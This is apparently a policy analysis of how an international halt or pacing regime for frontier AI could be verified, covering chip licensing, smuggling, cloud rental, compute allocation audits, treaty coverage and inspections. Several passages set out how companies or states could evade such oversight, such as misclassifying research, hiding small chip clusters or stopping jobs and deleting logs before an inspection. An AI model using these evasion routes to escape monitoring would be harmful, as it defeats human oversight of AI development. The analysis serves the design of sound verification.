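Licensing 99.9% of chips would still leave enough unlicensed for 21 illegal training runs a month if the total stock were 20 million chips, and 52 if it were 50 million. To keep the number of unlicensed chips below 950, a regime would need to license at least 99.995% of the smaller stock or 99.998% of the larger.

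Nobody knows the world stock anywhere near that precisely. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 the group corrected an error that had inflated one of its world totals by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. That is enough computing power for about a thousand of these runs. An evaluator who subtracts the licensed chips from an estimated total would mostly be measuring the error in the total.

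A better indicator is a direct estimate of the chips outside the scheme, like Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling, reported as an absolute number and compared with the threshold. Epoch AI's median of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents could supply about 700 simultaneous runs of 10^24 FLOP, with about 300 at the low end of its interval and about 1,700 at the high end. The estimate is very uncertain, but even at the low end, leakage on the scale seen under today's export controls would defeat a ban at 10^24 FLOP unless something else stopped the runs.

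An absolute number is also easier to compare between years. If 20,000 chips stay hidden while the stock grows from 20 million to 50 million, the licensed share rises from 99.9% to 99.96%, although the people hiding the chips can do as much as before, and perhaps more as algorithms improve.

The total still overstates the danger if the hidden chips are widely scattered. A university with 12 forgotten chips and a broker with 40 can't easily train a model together. An evaluator would therefore want to know the size of the largest hidden cluster as well as the total. For China, Epoch AI cites a *New York Times* investigation in which one seller said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, while another described a single order of 2,000. If those were H100s, 2,000 of them could perform 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks.

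Such a cluster would also be hard to find from outside. Based on Epoch AI's figures for power use, 950 H100s with their supporting equipment would draw about 1.4 megawatts, less than a thousandth of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. Matching their computing power with Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would take about 375 chips and 0.8 megawatts. Satellite images are much more useful for finding a project that needs a hundred thousand chips.

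The MIRI draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring, so the licensed share of chips would stay below 100% even if everyone obeyed. These small holdings could add up, since sixty clusters of that size would contain 960 H100-equivalents. A useful report would count small legal holdings separately from illegal ones.

The requirement is much easier to meet with a higher threshold. If a rule applied only above 10^26 FLOP, an actor would need to run about 95,000 H100-equivalents for a month to reach the threshold. If 99.9% of 20 million chips were licensed, the remaining 20,000 would need almost five months to reach it. A licensed share that is high enough for a pacing regime could therefore be far too low for a halt.

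### From holding chips to using them

A licence doesn't show what a chip is computing, and the holder may not know either, because cloud companies rent chips to customers worldwide. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were available to rent commercially. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which American rules generally allow.

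Renting enough computing power for a 10^24 FLOP run is cheap by industry standards. At about $2 an hour per chip, close to the market price of an H100 in 2024, renting 950 chips for a month would cost roughly $1.4 million. The customer would never own a chip, and every chip in the run could be under licence. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs a rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, to enforce its existing policies and to learn how people get around them. Under a prevention regime, cloud companies would also have to record how much computing power each customer used, because a customer could split a large run between several providers.

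### Verified compute allocation disclosures

The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed proposal for measuring use, called verified compute allocation disclosures. Companies would regularly publish how they divide their computing power between different kinds of work, and independent auditors would check the figures. Dean and Larsen set out four steps.

First, the company logs every job on its chips. Each entry records the type of chip, the time and the number of chip-hours. For research jobs, the company also records who started the job, the code and data it used, and any AI agents or further jobs it launched. For customer use, the company records the account, the model and the amount of text processed, and keeps a transcript unless it has promised the customer not to.

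Second, the company classifies the jobs. It converts different chips into a common unit and uses AI and human reviewers to decide which jobs count as capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI more capable. This includes training stronger models, experiments on algorithms and data, and the company's own use of AI to help with any of these. Work that improves both safety and capabilities also counts. The company also estimates how many chips were idle.

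Third, it publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks. The report gives the overall split, the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company classified as something other than capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

The sample could be quite good at detecting misclassified projects. If 10% of the computing power in the supposedly harmless category were really going to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time. If the figure were 1%, a single sample would include one only 26% of the time, but a year of fortnightly samples would almost certainly include several. This assumes that a reader could recognise a misclassified project from its description, which may be harder than getting one into the sample.

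In the fourth step, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides this work into checking that the chips the auditor can see are doing what the company claims and checking that the company has no other chips. The second check addresses the same question as the licensed share, but for a single company.

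Lifland argues that almost every plan for pacing needs these disclosures, including plans that don't mention computing power. Without them, a company could break a ban on using its newest models for research by running them on chips that the auditor didn't know about. He also prefers limits on research to limits on training runs alone. If companies had to delay training but could keep improving their algorithms, they would accumulate unused advances, and progress could jump once the authorities approved the next run.

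### What companies have disclosed so far

Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. Safeguards against misuse take 4%, other research takes another 4%, and 7% is idle. The remaining 2% serves customers but also feeds back into training, and Dean and Larsen count it towards capabilities, which brings that total to 66%.

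Real figures are much less complete. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which included a snapshot of how it allocated compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that in the week of 13–20 July, safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, and research driven by AI took about 12%.

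These are shares of research compute, so an evaluator can't compare them directly with Dean and Larsen's percentages. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing helps to connect the two. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. If research took about two-thirds of all compute, safety work took about 4% of the total, the same as the "other research" of the invented company. Lifland and colleagues suggested a minimum of 25% for safety work done in the open. The comparison is rough because it mixes figures for a week with figures for a half-year, and chip use with spending, and because Anthropic may define safety work differently.

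A single week chosen by the company is also a weak baseline. Companies' chip use varies over time, and a week in the middle of a large training run could look very different from the week after it. Anthropic says it expects the numbers to shift if companies coordinate on pacing, and it plans to give outside evaluators access to the underlying data. A long series of data collected before any cap took effect would make it much easier to judge whether the cap had changed anything.

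### Capping the share spent on capabilities

Dean and Larsen propose moving compute away from capabilities research and towards customers and safety. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. They use the term for a period in which AI systems do most AI research and each advance speeds up the next. They don't think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable regime in place. They published quickly and say they aren't very confident in any single detail. Their example of a slowed company still uses about 20% of its compute for capabilities research, which is above the proposed cap.

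Cutting the share from 64% to 15% would slow research by a smaller proportion. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes work done by AI. If labour stayed the same, the cut would reduce the speed of progress to (15 ÷ 64)^0.45, or about 52%, of what it was. The real slowdown could be larger, because AI systems that help with research also run on chips and would fall under the cap. Tadepalli argues that growth in research compute explains more of Anthropic's recent acceleration than METR's assessment implies, which strengthens the case for limiting research compute.

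*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the computing power behind 36 algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and concludes that caps on compute alone would probably achieve only a limited slowdown. If many useful ideas need only small experiments, researchers could keep finding them under a cap by choosing their experiments more carefully.

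A percentage cap also allows more research as a company grows. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. If a company's computing power grew at the same rate as its spending, 15% of it would equal 64% of the original amount after about 13 months at fourfold growth or 16 months at threefold. This is close to Dean and Larsen's estimate of a year's delay, though they may have reached it differently. An evaluator would need to know the amount of compute used for capabilities research each quarter, because that amount could quadruple while the percentage stayed at 15%.

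### How far an audit can be trusted

A company that wanted to keep its pace could describe capabilities research as something else, or have work done on computing power that its disclosure didn't cover. Dean and Larsen point out that misclassification needn't involve deliberate lying, since staff under pressure to meet a target may resolve every doubtful case in whichever way helps them meet it. They also acknowledge that the boundary between capabilities research and other work is hard to define, and that executives might deceive the auditor or fail to notice a conspiracy among their own staff.

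Dean and Larsen reply that the exact definition matters little as long as nobody can get large capability gains out of the work classified as harmless. They want companies to make the disclosures where false statements are penalised, first under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and later in financial reports or under stronger regulation. Chief executives and boards would then have a personal reason to check the numbers. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies were trying hard to cheat.

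That 6% is their own estimate for a system nobody has built. If it means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities might be using 21%. An auditor could still tell it apart from a company using 64%, so the method would be accurate enough to show whether a large reallocation had happened, but not to enforce a ban at 10^24 FLOP. For a company with OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, 6% is about 104,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 110 runs of that size a month.

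The disclosures would also cover only the companies that make them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading frontier developers together probably used less than half. Even perfect disclosures from all of them would probably have left most of the world's AI compute unexamined, including any in countries outside the regime.

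## How much of the world's frontier capacity a treaty covers

Licences and audits reach only the companies in countries that have accepted the regime, so an evaluator also needs to know which countries those are. A count of signatories is little help when a few countries hold almost all the capacity to build frontier systems, so a better indicator weights each state by what it holds:

capacity coverage = frontier capacity in states bound by the treaty ÷ frontier capacity in the world

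A treaty binds a state once the state has ratified it and the obligations have taken effect, which can be years after signing. The evidence here comes from estimates of where chips and developers are now, MIRI's proposals, and the NPT's membership record.

### Four kinds of capacity

"Capacity" can mean several things, and an evaluator should report each separately:

- the share of the world's installed AI chips, in H100-equivalents, that sit in member states;
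- the share of new AI chips that factories in member states make, or that nobody could make without a member's help;
- the share of frontier developers that member states can regulate;
- the share of the people able to advance frontier AI who work in member states.

Epoch AI estimates from customs records and Chinese production data that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. It also finds that American companies have developed every model at the frontier of its capability index since 2023. Two hypothetical treaties show how far coverage of this capacity can differ from a count of members. In the first, 150 states ratify, including China and every country in the chip supply chain except the United States. In the second, only the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea take part.

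| | 150 states without the United States | Five governments |
|---|---|---|
| Installed compute covered | At most 28% | At least 82% |
| Fabrication of leading chips covered | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| Developers of frontier models since 2023 | None | All |

The second treaty is far stronger, though negotiators would have to find a way to bind Taiwan's factories that Beijing, which doesn't recognise Taiwan as a state, could accept. It would also leave a lot of computing capacity uncovered. If 18% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 were in countries outside the treaty, that would be 3.6 million, enough for about 3,800 simultaneous month-long training runs at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

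The number of developers a treaty must cover depends on who qualifies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier companies in the United States and dozens of strong developers in China, so an unweighted count would rank China ahead. A chart by Dror Poleg weights by training compute instead, and shows that the two countries account for nearly all the compute used to train the notable models in Epoch AI's database. The pool of possible developers is much larger if the limit on training compute is low. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) puts the cost of a 10^23 FLOP training run at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, which thousands of organisations could pay.

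Researchers are the hardest to count. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) cites a ranking by *The Economist*, based on NeurIPS conference papers, in which China and the United States lead. A ranking based on conference papers omits researchers whose employers keep their work secret, and these are the people an evaluator of a research ban would most want to find.

### The balance between the United States and China

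Estimates of the American advantage over China range from about two to one to nine to one, depending mostly on what the analyst counts. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, for the research organisation Forethought, puts it at nine to one in AI compute. Epoch AI's shares imply about seven to one. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* forecast 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025, or about three to one. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, find 56 gigawatts of data centre power capacity in the United States and just over 24 in China.

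Counting chips overstates China's position. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of their computing power, according to Epoch AI customs data reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Electrical capacity includes data centres that do no AI work, and it overstates the share of countries whose chips use more electricity for the same calculation. A treaty with every country except China would cover 90% of capacity by computing power, about 82% by number of chips and about 78% by electricity. Computing power is the best of the three measures because training limits are set in FLOP.

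The Chinese figures are also the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. Everlyn and colleagues note that published estimates of China's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15.

Analysts can make better estimates for a single site. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images to identify the cooling units on four buildings, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and estimated a power capacity of 286 megawatts. They then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were probably installed. They estimated that the site had 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.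 That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

Seven per cent may be reassuring in a contest over who leads in AI, but it would not be under a halt. At the efficiency used in the earlier calculation for 950 chips, Horinger could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in less than nine hours, or in about 19 hours if its true capacity is at the bottom of the interval.

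A chip's location can mislead too, because its users may be in another country. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad make up almost half of the AI compute available to China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts the rented compute at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast may already be out of date. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) reports that a new American rule has closed the loophole that let Chinese developers rent American chips in overseas data centres.

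A chip can sit in Malaysia, belong to a Singaporean company and train models for a Chinese one. If Malaysia has joined the treaty and China hasn't, the chip counts as covered when coverage is measured by location. That is justified only if Malaysian officials can find out who is using the chip, so an evaluator should publish coverage by user as well as by location.

Projections several years ahead vary widely. In Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030, the United States has 3 to 17 times as much compute as Chinese firms can use, depending on how strictly Washington enforces its controls and how fast China's chip production grows.

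### Chokepoints in the chip supply chain

Production is even more concentrated than ownership. MIRI identifies four steps at which a few companies do almost all the work.

| Step | What it involves | Who dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Laying out the chip's circuits | American companies, mostly Nvidia |
| Fabrication | Making the processors from silicon | TSMC, in Taiwan |
| Lithography | Printing the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML, in the Netherlands, the only maker of the machines |
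| Memory | Stacking fast memory beside the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States |

Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, guesses that about three factories make all the logic dies, the parts of AI chips that do the calculating. If that is right, inspectors would have only about three sites to watch. Such chokepoints also make small countries unusually important. The Netherlands has little AI compute, but if it stayed out and sold lithography machines to anyone, a treaty's control over future chips would slowly fail. Even if it joined, the machines ASML had already delivered would keep working.

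Huawei's progress is the best test of how well the chokepoints hold, because the United States and its allies have restricted China's chip industry for years. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's number, and that its flagship chip has a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Huawei's total output, measured in computing power, would then be about 4% of Nvidia's. They expect Huawei to stay around four years behind until 2030, because its manufacturing partner can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC and China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines before then. Epoch AI projects that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall from just under 4% of Nvidia's to about 1% by 2028.

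Huawei's output is still large in absolute terms. Its 2026 flagship has about half the performance of an H100, so 1.5 million of them would add roughly 750,000 H100-equivalents in a year. *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) describes a national effort to get more out of immersion deep ultraviolet lithography, an older technique, which could narrow the gap. Export controls have kept China far behind Nvidia, but they have not come close to holding it to a 10^24 FLOP limit.

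China also controls chokepoints in the chip supply chain. It holds about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors and supplies more than 5% of American chipmakers' equipment and materials, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). But Epoch AI calculates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruption of the chip supply as the United States. If China stayed outside a treaty and the treaty's members cut off its chips, China could retaliate, but the exchange would probably hurt China more.

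### How long an outsider would need

A treaty that covers 95% of frontier capacity could be ample or useless, depending on what the actors with the other 5% can do. The most important measure over several years is therefore the non-party lead time, which is how long the strongest actor outside the treaty would need to reach the level the treaty bans. If China stayed outside the MIRI draft, its lead time to a 10^24 FLOP run would be a matter of hours. The measure is more informative when the banned level is a dangerous capability that nobody has reached yet.

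Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that the gap may widen to nine months. Scher and colleagues accordingly expect that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries halted without global enforcement, the next actor might take a couple of years to catch up. These estimates are for reaching today's frontier, and nobody knows how much further away superintelligence is.

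Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones can differ by months depending on the method. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that companies release models in jumps, so a follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's. Suppose a Chinese model released in October scores 50, and American models scored 48 in January and 52 in April. The gap is nine months measured from the January model and six from the April one. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's results and compare the lines. Measuring the gap in test scores instead of months can give a different impression. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found a gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, which could be taken for parity.

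For a level that nobody has reached, an evaluator needs a projection. Let *R* be the compute needed to reach the banned level with today's algorithms, and *A* the largest training run the outsider could carry out now. If the outsider's compute is multiplied by *g* each year, and better algorithms divide the requirement by *a*, then

lead time in years = ln(*R* ÷ *A*) ÷ ln(*g* × *a*)

The table assumes that the outsider starts a thousandfold short. The threefold rate for algorithms is the historical one that Scher and colleagues cite.

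| Outsider's compute each year | Algorithmic gain each year | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 3-fold | 3.9 years |
| Stays the same | 3-fold | 6.3 years |
| Shrinks by a fifth | 3-fold | 7.9 years |
| Shrinks by a fifth | 1.5-fold | 38 years |

In this example, cutting off all new chips to the outsider, so that its existing stock wears out, only doubles the lead time. Slowing its algorithmic progress as well increases the lead time almost tenfold. A treaty could cover nearly all chip production and still gain only a few years if outsiders can keep improving their methods or copying them from members.

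If every assumption holds, the lead time gets one year shorter with each year that passes. A drop from four years in early 2028 to three and a half in early 2029 would therefore be good news, because the projected date would have moved from early 2032 to the middle of that year. Publishing the projected date would keep readers from mistaking such a drop for a setback.

Theft could suddenly shorten the lead time. Parrack argues that the American lead is largely illusory as long as China could steal model weights or algorithmic secrets. Parrack also argues that frontier companies are not on track to protect themselves against a state. An outsider can also start from models whose weights developers have published. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

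Parrack's main argument is about the United States slowing down alone, which would make China the strongest outsider. He thinks the United States could do this without falling behind because its lead in compute is several years, compared with a few months in research. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which he estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could therefore slow its research by nearly half and still keep pace. The argument depends on export controls remaining effective, and much of the advantage would erode under Rhodium Group's lower scenarios.

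### The case for a partial treaty

MIRI concedes that a halt can't remove the risk entirely without global coverage, and that if only some states join, the most cautious slow down while reckless ones race ahead. It argues that a treaty can still work if its members control the chips. They would refuse to sell AI chips or manufacturing equipment to outsiders, whose existing stock would wear out. Monitoring members' chips would keep outsiders from renting them secretly. Citizens of member states could not fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere in the world. States that joined would get access to supervised computing power and help with the costs, while those that refused would face import bans on their AI services. The draft treaty's escalating penalties, up to seizing or disabling hardware, would apply to outsiders as well as members.

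The argument is strongest for small outsiders and much weaker if the United States or China stays out. MIRI assumes that both countries and their allies would join, and no other country could currently build state-of-the-art chips without them. At the end of 2025 China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents. If it lost a fifth of its remaining stock every year and could replace none of it, the total would take about 34 years to fall below the 950 needed to complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in a month. An outsider starting with 20,000 would take about 14 years, so waiting for chips to wear out is too slow to be the main defence.

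Better algorithms would meanwhile reduce the number of chips required. MIRI accepts that algorithmic progress outside the treaty could cancel the members' advantage in compute, but expects this to take a compute-poor state many years. At the historical rate of progress, the cluster needed to match a month-long 10^24 FLOP run would shrink from 950 chips to 16 in under four years. The MIRI draft lets anyone keep up to 16 chips unmonitored. An isolated state with few chips would surely progress more slowly. If its requirement shrank by only 1.4-fold a year, the same reduction would take around 12 years.

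How fast non-member states advanced would depend partly on who worked there. MIRI worries that because so few people can advance frontier AI, even a handful of emigrants could help an outsider disproportionately. It proposes to discourage travel by researchers with sensitive knowledge, arrest those who do banned work abroad and pay others to move into safer fields. An evaluator could track how many researchers leave for non-member states each year, though the loss of a few exceptional people would matter more than the total. Firms outside the treaty could also undercut those inside it, and the firms that lost business would lobby their governments to leave or never join.

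### What the NPT's membership shows

MIRI hopes for adherence at least equal to that of the NPT, which became permanent in 1995. The NPT has 191 parties, almost every state in the world, which makes it one of the most successful treaties ever made by that measure. But all four states that have nuclear weapons besides the original five are outside it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined, withdrew and built nuclear weapons.

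The two or three per cent of states outside the NPT accounted for every new nuclear power, partly because states that wanted the bomb had reason to stay out. Even so, the pattern shows that an evaluator should look at the states outside a treaty. A high coverage figure can also include capacity that the treaty doesn't restrain. The five original nuclear powers, for example, are members of the NPT, which lets them keep their weapons.

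The world has so far survived four nuclear states outside the NPT. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence built outside the treaty as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange, and on that view a treaty that only matched the NPT's membership record would fail. MIRI's answer is enforcement, and it cites the severe sanctions on North Korea and the repeated sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme. North Korea kept its weapons despite the sanctions, so that example supports acting early much more than it supports sanctions.

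North Korea's path also makes withdrawal an important warning sign. The NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. The MIRI draft would give members more time to react by requiring a departing state to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its chip clusters. The state would remain subject to forcible measures afterwards. A small state might comply, but it is hard to see who would make the United States or China dismantle anything if either decided to leave. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state that kept its chips could break out quickly, whereas one that had given up its chips and factories might need a decade or more to rebuild.

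Evaluators should weight each withdrawal by the capacity the departing country holds, and work out in advance how far coverage would fall if a given member left. Coverage of installed compute would fall from 82% to about 10% if the United States left the five-government treaty, and to 72% if China left. A government preparing to leave may, for instance, stockpile memory chips, delay registering new data centres or stop paying its share of the inspectors' budget before it gives formal notice.

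A treaty can cover much less than its membership suggests, because states can join with reservations, which exempt them from parts of the text. Many parties to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, reserved the right to use them against states that used them first or had not joined. This reduced much of the ban to a promise not to use the weapons first. A state that ratified an AI treaty might similarly exempt its military data centres. If those held a tenth of its chips, an evaluator should count only the other nine-tenths as covered and treat the exempt tenth as a possible site for the strongest project outside the treaty.

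## Inspections: how many, where, and what they can detect

Even when a country has joined a treaty without reservations, someone has to check what its data centres are doing. Most of the evidence on how well inspections work comes from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. For AI, there are detailed proposals, and the European Commission has had some powers to carry out checks since August 2026.

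The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 activities for 2025, along with almost 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 checks of seals. The agency has about 350 inspectors, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*. Nuclear Engineering International reports that they spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, or about 40 days each. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has roughly 100 inspectors.

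*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 analysis by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the states inspected each other 95% of the time and used inspectors from an international institution 5% of the time. Under one such treaty, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Treaties among many states used international inspectors 47% of the time. Hundreds of states can't easily organise visits to one another, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

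Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore want an AI treaty to rely mainly on continuous data about electricity, chip exports and cloud services, with inspections when something looks wrong. However, their data only record what negotiators chose, so they can't show which choices caught more cheats.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

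Iraq came close to building a bomb before the 1991 Gulf War even though it had accepted IAEA inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts that inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites while a secret weapons programme operated in adjacent buildings. The number of inspections in Iraq would not have shown that the regime was failing.

States had asked the inspectors to account for declared material, not to search for secret sites. Baker collects experts' explanations for this gap, but warns that the experts usually offer little evidence. Negotiators seem to have assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report secret sites, and that most states couldn't build a complete nuclear fuel cycle alone. They also thought states would never accept letting inspectors go anywhere, and they knew of no good way to find hidden facilities.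 AI negotiators could make a similar mistake by assuming that satellites would reveal any data centre that mattered, even though a cluster large enough to break the MIRI draft's training limit could draw too little power to stand out.

After Iraq, the IAEA began to use powers it had neglected, such as taking environmental samples. It also negotiated Additional Protocols, agreements that give inspectors access to many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. Each state has to accept its own protocol, so more than thirty years later some states are still not covered.

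### The track record of verification

Baker reviewed nuclear agreements of three types, which stop new states from getting nuclear weapons, limited American and Soviet or Russian weapons, or ban nuclear tests. The strongest widely used system of each type had no known major failure. Baker also found no case in about fifty years of a state trying to divert enough material for a bomb from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. The international network of test sensors detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests.

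Weaker systems did much worse. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under the older type of IAEA agreement, and the agency's safeguards failed to reveal them.

The good results come from very few trials. Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious cheating against each of the strongest systems, and calls the Additional Protocols nearly untested against secret weapons work. If a system faced three attempts and detected all three, its true detection rate could still be as low as 37%, since a system with that rate would detect all three about one time in twenty.

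Successful cheats could also be missing from the record. Baker doubts there are many, because states want nuclear weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, and both require others to know about them. This argument is weaker for AI, because a government that built a very capable system in secret might gain more by using it quietly than by announcing it.

### What clean inspections prove

An evaluator can work out how much a run of clean inspections should reduce suspicion. Let *p* be the initial chance that a country has a hidden programme and *d* the chance that inspectors would detect it in any one year. After *n* years in which they find nothing,

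remaining chance = *p*(1 − *d*)^*n* ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*)^*n* + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose the initial chance that a hidden programme exists is 20%. If inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting it each year, three clean years, meaning years without a detection, reduce that chance to 0.025 ÷ 0.825, or about 3%. If they see only declared sites and have just a 5% chance of detecting it each year, three clean years reduce that chance only to about 18%.

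| Clean years | 50% yearly detection | 20% yearly detection | 5% yearly detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 17% | 19% |
| 3 | 3% | 11% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 8% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 3% | 13% |

An annual detection rate of 5% would take about 41 years to give the reassurance that a rate of 50% gives in three. More visits help only if they raise the chance of finding something hidden, and tripling the visits to declared sites might hardly change that chance.

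The formula treats each year as an independent chance to find the programme, which is often too optimistic. Suppose half of all hidden programmes are in places where inspectors would certainly find them within a year, and the other half are in places inspectors never see. The detection rate in the first year is 50%, as in the table's best column. If inspectors find nothing that year, the probability that a hidden programme exists falls to 11%. Further years without a finding don't lower it, because any remaining programme must be in a place inspectors never see. Iraq's adjacent buildings were probably closer to this case.

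Countries can also start new programmes. If a country without one had a 2% chance of starting one each year, even inspectors with a 50% detection rate could never lower the estimated probability that it has one below about 2%.

Random visits work quite well for registered data centres, but they would not find unregistered ones. Suppose a treaty covers 2,000 registered data centres and 20 of them are running banned training jobs. Visiting about 280 at random would give a 95% chance of reaching at least one offender, and an agency the size of the IAEA could easily make that many visits. The IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting the diversion of its most sensitive declared material.

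### Why challenge inspections go unused

Challenge inspections are meant to reach places that routine visits miss. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that no state has ever demanded such an inspection.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the absence of inspection requests to politics. States hold back when a great power protects the suspected violator. An accuser may also have to reveal how it got its information, and it looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The problem could be worse under an AI treaty, because two of the most likely suspects, the United States and China, are great powers. Some agreements also require a vote before an inspection. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which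 has not entered into force, would require approval from 30 of the 51 members of its executive council.

A year with no challenge inspections could mean that no state suspected a violation or that no state was willing to accuse another. To tell these apart, an evaluator could count the suspicions that states raised in private or in public and see how many led to an inspection.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers, so that an anomaly in computing data would start an inspection without any state having to accuse another. The difficulty is false alarms. Suppose an authority monitors 10,000 sites, of which 10 are cheating. If the trigger catches 8 of the 10 and also goes off at 1% of the honest sites, inspectors will visit about 108 sites and find violations at 8. The authority could manage 100 wasted visits, but the owners of the honest sites would press for a less sensitive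 trigger. An evaluator should therefore check whether the authority has changed the trigger level, as well as how often it sends inspectors.

### Better indicators than the number of visits

Inspectors' right of access is easy to measure. For AI, the indicator would be the share of registered computing power that inspectors may visit unannounced. The nearest nuclear equivalent is the share of states with comprehensive safeguards agreements that also have an Additional Protocol, which was 75% (137 of 182) at the end of 2024. Treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia instead capped inspections at between 10 and 28 a year.

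The amount of notice inspectors must give probably matters more for AI than for nuclear material. IAEA inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three suspected sites in Iran, and Iran struggled to explain them. A training run leaves no such residue, so an operator with a day's warning could stop the job and delete the logs, though moving 950 chips would be harder.

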